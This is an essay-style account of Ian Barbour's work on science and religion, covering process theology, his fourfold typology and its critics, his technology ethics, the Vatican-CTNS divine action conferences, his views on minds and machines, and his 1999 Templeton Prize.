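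John Polkinghorne objected that a God who can only persuade is too weak to be a basis for Christian hope, since such a God could neither raise the dead nor guarantee that good will finally prevail. He also doubted that physics supports Whitehead's division of reality into separate events, because quantum theory describes continuous change as well as sudden jumps. Joseph Laracy, a Catholic priest, assessed Barbour's work from the standpoint of Aquinas in a 2021 book. Followers of Aquinas hold that God gives everything its existence and works through natural causes without competing with them. To them, a God who is one influence among several seems less than the creator of all things from nothing.

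Barbour himself warned in the first chapter of the 1990 book that "Christianity should never be equated with any metaphysical system", and that thinkers can distort both science and religion to fit a theory that claims to explain everything. For example, the medieval synthesis of Christianity with Aristotle became an obstacle when the church used its authority to defend Aristotle's science against Galileo. Barbour also changed parts of Whitehead's theory to give God more transcendence and allow for a self that continues through time.

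The process theologian John Cobb wrote in *A Personal Appreciation* that Barbour used process thought to deal with certain problems, while Cobb himself saw both science and theology from its perspective. Murphy thought that Barbour had nevertheless moved closer to a full synthesis since his earlier books.

Barbour used Whitehead's philosophy too cautiously to be accused of replacing Christianity with it, but his caution does not answer Polkinghorne's objection. A stronger account of transcendence helps only if it means that God can bring about the final good without the world's cooperation. Barbour also wanted a philosophy that would unify what science and theology describe, but the more freely he adjusted Whitehead's to suit Christian tradition, the less independent support it could give that tradition.

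### Is the typology too simple?

The historian Geoffrey Cantor and his co-author Chris Kenny argued in *Barbour's Fourfold Way* (2001) that the typology is of little use, especially to historians. They held that "science" and "religion" have meant different things at different times, so no fixed list of relationships between them can fit the past. They thought it anachronistic to apply "conflict" to earlier periods. They recommended biography instead, because it shows how one person combined scientific and religious ideas in a particular setting.

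In *On Typologies for Relating Science and Religion* (2002), Barbour replied that he had never treated the types as exclusive. He complained that his critics had not cited any of his historical chapters, in which he had rejected the picture of science and religion as opposing armies. He compared a typology to a guidebook, which helps newcomers find their way but does not replace going there. Students in an introductory course need to know the range of views, and there is seldom time to teach it through biographies.

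This is a good defence of the typology as a teaching aid, and it concedes most of what the historians wanted. Barbour's examples show why they were worried. He puts Gilkey under independence, but some of Gilkey's other writings belong under dialogue, as do Torrance's later ones. Arthur Peacocke is a main example of integration, yet he wrote that it made no theological difference whether the Big Bang theory won. Newton or Galileo would be harder to classify than these three, who were modern authors and had set out their positions in print.

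Barbour also admitted that the boundaries between his four types depend on judgment. He counted Peacocke's idea of God as the highest level in nature, acting on the levels below, as integration, because Peacocke revised traditional doctrine extensively. He thought Polkinghorne's idea that God acts by an input of information might count as dialogue, because Polkinghorne revised less. Ted Peters proposed eight categories instead, and Willem Drees proposed nine, partly because Drees objected to grouping materialists with biblical literalists. Barbour answered that narrower categories are more precise but leave more views unclassified. At a workshop in Pune, India, some participants said that a Hindu culture needed a fifth type, tolerance. Barbour left open whether that was a new type or a form of independence or dialogue.

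In 2008 the theologian Taede Smedes made a different criticism, that Barbour's search for unity echoed logical positivism, the movement that had tried to make science the standard for all meaningful statements. He argued that Barbour, Peacocke and Polkinghorne had absorbed "scientism", an unspoken trust in scientific ways of thinking, from their training, and so approached God's action as if it were a scientific problem.

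Barbour replied that he and the other two had been reading Kuhn, not the positivists, when they began writing on religion, and that positivists dismissed metaphysics. He defined scientism more narrowly, as the claim that science is the only path to knowledge or that matter is the fundamental reality, and he rejected both claims. He added that theologians have always used the ideas of their time. The early creeds, for instance, describe Christ in terms taken from Greek philosophy.

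Barbour was right about positivism, but Smedes's worry does not depend on it. A person can reject materialism and still expect an account of God's action to resemble a causal explanation. Barbour nearly conceded this when he wrote that perhaps he had "not been cautious enough" with process philosophy.

Barbour then classified Smedes under independence. Smedes had described a group of Dutch scientists and theologians who met for fourteen years after nearly disbanding for lack of problems to discuss. Barbour thought this sounded more like monologues than dialogue. His answer shows that the typology favors dialogue and integration. He presents independence as a way out of conflict, and dialogue and integration as ways beyond independence, so anyone who prefers to keep the subjects apart appears to have stopped halfway.

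### Values for judging a technology

Barbour had written about technology long before the second series of lectures. He published *Science and Secularity: The Ethics of Technology* in 1970 and *Technology, Environment and Human Values* in 1980, and co-wrote *Energy and American Values* (1982). In the 1993 book he regarded technology as an instrument of power that people can redirect, though with difficulty, because those who profit from it resist change. He rejected both the optimists, who see mainly benefits, and the pessimists, who think technology has escaped human control.

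He judged technologies by nine values, which Barbour listed again in his last article:

| Individual | Social | Environmental |
|---|---|---|
| Food and health | Social justice | Resource sustainability |
| Meaningful work | Participatory freedom | Environmental protection |
| Personal fulfilment | Economic development | Respect for all forms of life |

"Participatory freedom" means having a part in the decisions that affect one's life, not merely the absence of government regulation. Barbour wanted his values to be usable in public debate, so he chose ones that religious and secular people could share. The book applies these values to agriculture, energy and computers.

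Agriculture shows how the values work together. In *Response to Critiques of Ethics in an Age of Technology* (1996), Barbour wrote that 250,000 children were dying every week of malnutrition and related diseases. Yet landowners in Central America used the best land for export crops, because rich countries could pay more than local people. Those exports were a failure by the standards of food and justice, though a measure of economic development alone might count them as a success. Barbour said he could do without carnations grown on land that had once fed Colombians. Pesticides endangered the health of migrant farm workers, most of them Hispanic. Feeding grain to cattle in feedlots reduced the human food supply and harmed the animals, so concern for hungry people and concern for cattle were both reasons against it.

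When the values conflicted, Barbour ranked living things by the richness of experience they are capable of. His ethics relied most on process thought here. He held that all creatures have value because all have some experience, but that some have more value than others. He thought it right to kill malarial mosquitoes, and to make animals suffer if starving children needed the protein.

In *Birds, Barbour, and Boats* (1996), Robert Stivers, who taught religion in Washington State, thought this ranking too human-centred. He argued that people have used similar rankings to justify the rule of men over women and whites over blacks, and that a theory of human superiority would make it easier to exploit other species. He proposed that people start from respect for all creatures and accept that every species lives by using others, without claiming that humans deserve to use them. He also thought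 Barbour underestimated how far technology runs out of control. Each summer, power boats drove the birds from his bay on Puget Sound, though no one in the community had decided that this should happen.

Barbour answered that people could misuse Stivers's view just as easily, by using the idea that we all "consume and are consumed" to excuse predation. He placed himself between those who would sacrifice individual animals to the ecosystem and those who give each animal rights. On technology, he pointed out that Stivers was campaigning for laws to protect old forests, which would make little sense if technology were unstoppable.

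Stivers admitted that he swats mosquitoes and eats meat, and that any moral choice involves some ranking. Unlike Barbour's proposal, his gives no way to decide between a child and a mosquito. But Barbour's ranking is easiest to apply in such extreme cases. It gives much less guidance about the boats, where the human interest is recreation and the birds are losing their habitat. Barbour's other environmental values give more guidance there.

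Frederick Ferré, a philosopher at the University of Georgia, had the opposite kind of complaint. In *Technology and the Future*, Ferré (1996) admired Barbour's balance but wished he had been "even more visionary". Most of Barbour's solutions required industrial societies to change their values, and Ferré doubted that reasonable argument would be enough to make them. Following Whitehead, he held that circumstances push societies to change while ideals pull them. In his view, the economic failures of the communist governments had helped to bring down the Berlin Wall, and so had the hope of freedom that people kept alive when it seemed impossible.

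Barbour replied that people usually accused him of being too visionary. He agreed that change needs an attractive picture of a better life, and thought such a picture would do more than moral lectures to persuade people to consume less. But he wanted the picture to be at least partly achievable. He had finished the book when the end of the Cold War gave him some grounds for optimism. By the time he replied to Ferré, the 1994 elections had given Republicans control of Congress, and he saw less concern there for justice or the environment. He said he still had hope for the long run, but no optimism about the next few years.

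## What part did the CTNS and Vatican conferences play in his later work?

In *Religion in an Age of Science*, Barbour asked how God can act if scientific laws govern the world. Christian theologians call this the question of divine action, and the chapter *God And Nature* reviews the answers they had given. In the 1990s Barbour discussed the question with physicists, biologists, philosophers and other theologians at conferences that the Vatican Observatory ran with the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, California.

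### How the conferences began

In 1979, CTNS recounts, Pope John Paul II called for "fruitful concord between science and faith". George Coyne, the Jesuit astronomer who directed the Vatican's observatory, responded with a study week in 1987 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, to mark three hundred years since Newton's *Principia*. *Falsifiability and Traction in Theories of Divine Action* (Jones 2010) reports that twenty-one scholars attended, Protestants as well as Catholics. The first paper in the resulting book, *Physics, Philosophy and Theology* (1988), is Barbour's "Ways of Relating Science and Theology", the earliest version of his fourfold typology.

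Coyne then proposed five more conferences over ten years, and CTNS joined him as co-sponsor in 1990. The organisers thought scientists too often set the agenda in meetings with theologians. They chose divine action as the common subject because theologians had raised it themselves.

In *Remembering Arthur Peacocke*, Barbour (2008) described how the meetings worked. Authors sent in drafts three months ahead, and all the participants wrote responses. The group then spent five days discussing the drafts and responses, in far more detail than most conferences allow. Afterwards, the authors revised their papers for publication.

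The five conferences took place in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1998 and 2000. Counterbalance puts those of 1996 and 1998 in July, but June is more likely for both. Crain (1997), in *Divine Action and the Natural Sciences*, gives June 1996, and the note on Barbour's own paper gives June 1998. There are eight books altogether, but sources give different totals. The Vatican Observatory's *Books (essay collections)* lists only the five on divine action. Counterbalance counts six by adding the 1988 volume. CTNS leaves that one out but adds a retrospective and a volume on natural evil to those five, for a total of seven.

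Barbour wrote chapters for at least three of the conference volumes: the 1988 volume, the 1998 volume on evolution and the 1999 volume on neuroscience. He has no chapter in the volume on chaos theory.

### Five models of God and evolution

Barbour began his chapter in the 1998 volume, "Five Models of God and Evolution", with changes in biology since Darwin, including the proposal that complex systems organise themselves and that natural selection is therefore not the only source of order. According to Counterbalance's summary, he then compared five accounts of how God might act in such a world without breaking its laws.

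The physicist Paul Davies suggested that God designed the laws under which matter organises itself. On this view, God created a world in which mutations can help animals survive, but did not arrange the individual mutations. This makes suffering easier to explain, as an unavoidable part of the process, but Barbour worried that it left only the absent God of deism. William Stoeger, an astronomer at the Vatican Observatory, tried to avoid that result by following Aquinas, but Barbour thought this undermined human freedom.

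Other participants, like William Pollard before them, located God's action in quantum events. Because the possible outcomes have the same energy, God could choose between them without adding energy. Barbour asked whether God determines all quantum events or only some.

Arthur Peacocke held that God acts on the world as a whole, much as a larger system constrains its parts. When someone heats a pan of liquid from below, for example, the pattern of circulation affects how each molecule moves. Barbour objected that the universe has no spatial boundary, and that relativity leaves no clear meaning for "the world as a whole". In a fourth account, God's action is like communicating information. Barbour thought this failed to express God's intention of creating loving and responsible people.

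Barbour preferred a fifth model, from process thought, in which God influences integrated beings at every level. He could therefore accept quantum indeterminacy and the influence of wholes on parts without treating either as the only way God acts in the world. The model is more flexible than its rivals, but it makes the effects of God's influence harder to identify. For example, a biologist studying a helpful mutation would see the same thing whether or not God had been drawing the organism towards something better.

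### Russell on creation, chance and time

Robert John Russell, who had adopted critical realism from *Issues*, taught at Carleton before he founded CTNS in 1981. He was general editor of the conference books. In *Religion and the Theories of Science* he disagreed with Barbour about creation, quantum events and time.

In 1966 Barbour dismissed creation out of nothing as "not a Biblical concept", according to INTERS, which cites eleven biblical passages against him. By 1990 he accepted the doctrine as a statement that the world depends on God for its existence. Russell thought Barbour gave up useful evidence by giving so little importance to a first moment of time. Russell proposed treating the doctrine as the core of a Lakatos research programme, with two outer hypotheses: what depends on God is finite, and what is finite has a finite past. A Big Bang with a first moment would then support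 the doctrine as a "character witness" rather than an eyewitness.

Russell accepted that evidence could also count against the doctrine, such as a finding that the universe had an infinite past. His position is bolder than Barbour's, but it puts the doctrine at less risk than it seems to, because a theologian faced with an infinite past could keep the doctrine's core and drop the claim that dependence on God requires a beginning, which Aquinas had never accepted.

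They also disagreed about Pollard's proposal. Barbour objected that a God who decided every quantum event would predestine everything and be responsible for evil. Russell replied that God could act in quantum events without controlling everything. Most of these events only produce the ordinary world, with its regularities and chances, and God might aim at a particular effect only occasionally. A quantum event can alter a DNA molecule, offspring can inherit the change, and natural selection can spread it through a species. The physical causes of a quantum event are incomplete, so God could supply the rest without violating a law.

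Barbour and Peacocke both spoke of higher levels influencing lower ones, but the early universe had no organisms or minds through which God could act. Russell therefore had good reason to look at the quantum level. He acknowledged two difficulties with his proposal. It assumes that quantum chance reflects real indeterminacy in nature, but the physicist David Bohm produced a deterministic version of quantum theory. It also makes the problem of evil harder, since a God who can steer one mutation could presumably prevent another that causes disease.

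The disagreement about time affects process thought directly. Process thinkers hold that the future is open even to God, whose experience grows as events occur. That seems to require a single present moment for the whole universe, and special relativity does not provide one. Two observers passing each other at an everyday speed v disagree about which events at a distance d are happening "now", by approximately

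Δt = v × d / c²

where c is the speed of light. Someone strolling past a park bench and someone sitting on it differ by about four days over what is happening now in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Russell concluded that physics gives no support to a universal flow of time, though he did not think it supported a timeless universe either.

Barbour had suggested that God is present in every event and so need not wait for light to arrive. That explains how God could know about distant events, but not the order in which they would be added to God's experience. Polkinghorne suggested to Russell that the microwave radiation left over from the early universe might provide a standard frame for a cosmic "present". Barbour needed some answer of this kind because he had himself used relativity to criticise Peacocke.

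### Peacocke, the closest ally

Barbour felt he had more in common with Peacocke than with any other contemporary writer. They corresponded in the 1980s and became friends. Both favoured a theology of nature and thought that God shares in the world's suffering. After Peacocke died in 2006, Barbour set out four differences between them, which he considered minor compared with their agreement.

Peacocke thought that experience first appeared when evolution produced suitably organised creatures. Barbour followed process thinkers in ascribing a rudimentary inner side to simpler beings. They therefore also disagreed about how God guides evolution. Peacocke saw no need for God to give evolution any special direction, because he thought natural causes could account for the appearance of persons. In his last book, he suggested that God might influence the world mainly through human experience. Barbour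 thought this departed from the biblical view that God's Spirit is active throughout creation.

They also differed over why God does not prevent evil. Peacocke held that God chose to limit his own power so that free persons could emerge. Process thinkers hold that no being, not even God, could have all the power, since every being is affected by others. Barbour doubted that chosen limits could be distinguished from necessary ones in God's case, because God's free choice and unchanging nature might be the same.

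On creation out of nothing, Barbour thought Peacocke gave more weight to God's transcendence than Whitehead had, but that the difference was small. He conceded that if the Big Bang was a unique beginning, there were at first no creatures or past events to limit God, who might then have acted much more unilaterally. He recognised that this meant revising Whitehead. He wrote that he had "adapted rather than adopted" Whitehead's view, and he thought most of his changes had brought him closer to Peacocke.

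### Persons and machines

Barbour admitted that he, Peacocke and Polkinghorne had paid little attention to neuroscience before the 1990s. He took it up for the June 1998 conference in Poland. In *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Nature* (1999), he argued that a person is an embodied, emotional and social unity, not a soul inside a body. He drew on the Bible and on neuroscience, including the case of a patient with a brain tumour who could describe the right emotional reactions to a violent film but could not feel them, and could not make everyday decisions.

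Barbour used similar evidence to argue against the view that the mind is software that could run equally well on neurons or transistors. He cited Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who pointed out that people learn to ride a bicycle by practice, not by acquiring rules. They thought that separating software from hardware repeated the old separation of mind from body. Cog, a robot at MIT with a "head" and "hands", came closer to Barbour's view of persons because it learned to coordinate eye and hand by grasping objects.

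His examples date from the 1990s. He thought learning networks had little potential for creative novelty, and later systems have proved him wrong. He also wrote that the brain has 1,000 trillion neurons. It has about 86 billion, and his figure is closer to estimates of the number of connections between them.

Barbour did not think metaphysics ruled out conscious computers, but he suspected that consciousness needs forms of organisation or properties of nerve cells that silicon lacks, so conscious computers might prove empirically impossible. Process thought did not settle the question for him, because it holds that mere aggregates such as stones have no unified experience, and a computer might be such an aggregate. Researchers still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious and have no agreed test. Barbour held that if robots could suffer, people would have a duty to minimise their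 suffering, as with animals, and that robots would have moral responsibilities of their own.

### What critics said about the series

Steven Crain admired the conferences but thought theology was still the weaker partner. The books on cosmology and chaos begin with scientific introductions too technical for most theologians. They contain nothing of comparable depth on the resurrection or the Holy Spirit, although Christians regard these as central cases of God's action. Crain also noted that the first three volumes leave out Christianity's dialogue with other religions. Barbour later conceded that he, Peacocke and Polkinghorne had done little to apply their ideas to Islam or Asian traditions.

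Crain's most serious complaint was that nobody had properly answered Mary Hesse, whose paper in the 1988 volume challenged the realism that most participants shared. Hesse argued that the mathematics of successive theories improves steadily, while scientists' ideas of what the world is made of can change abruptly. For example, Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether he believed in. Hesse concluded that physics cannot establish truths about the substance of nature that matter to theology.

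Hesse's argument is a bigger problem for Russell than for Barbour. Russell's account of divine action depends on a particular interpretation of quantum theory, and a later theory could keep the equations and discard the indeterminacy. Barbour did not try to derive God from physics, but he argued that modern science fits a world of interrelated events better than a world of lasting substances, and Hesse's argument applies to that claim too.

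In the retrospective volume of 2008, Philip Clayton, who had co-edited the volume on quantum mechanics, complained that many of the theories lacked "traction". He meant that nothing in science, history or philosophy could count for or against them. He argued that consistency with science is not enough, because many incompatible theologies are consistent with it. He thought proposals about quantum events could meet this standard. Jones applied the same standard to the idea that God lures the world forward, and found the idea untestable. Clayton also regretted that the participants had not worked towards a shared position.

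The Danish theologian Niels Gregersen was more generous in the same volume, writing that whether the project succeeded depends on what one wanted from it. Jones agreed that consensus was an unrealistic goal. That is a fair answer to the complaint about disagreement, but it does not address the problem of testing. Barbour had expected evidence to build up over time, but after a decade of discussion he still had none that could decide between his model of divine action and Peacocke's.

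### The Templeton Prize

The Templeton Prize's organisers announced Barbour's $1.24 million award in New York in March 1999. They honoured him for developing the dialogue between science and religion and for advocating ethics in technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Templeton winner coaxed science and religion to talk*. The Los Angeles Times reported that he would accept the prize privately at Buckingham Palace on 11 May, with a public ceremony to follow at the Kremlin. Peacocke won the prize in 2001 and Polkinghorne in 2002.

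Barbour's acceptance address was about breaking down barriers. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Ian Barbour*, he used the example of cloning to show that people have to decide what is right as well as hear from scientists what is possible. Religion News Service's *Physicist theologian Ian Barbour wins Templeton religion prize* (1999) quotes him as saying that "neither community has the whole truth". He wanted theologians to rethink their concepts of God and scientists to recognise the limits of science.

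In Christianity Today's *Physicist Wins Religion Award* (1999), the theologian Alister McGrath worried that Barbour's rethinking compromised God's transcendence and so lent support to naturalism, which excludes God from the world. The charge about naturalism is unfair, since Barbour's God takes part in every event, and Barbour avoided calling himself a naturalist even in the limited sense that Peacocke accepted. The worry about transcendence is stronger. In 2008 Barbour wrote that experiences of awe and holiness require believers to speak of God's power over the world as well as within it, but he never fully explained how a God who only persuades could have power over the world.

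He gave $1 million of the prize, about four-fifths, to CTNS. He chose it for its work bringing scientists and theologians together, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Physicist to Donate $1-Million of Award* (1999). The money was to set up an endowment and support scholarships for students and teachers attending the center's programs.
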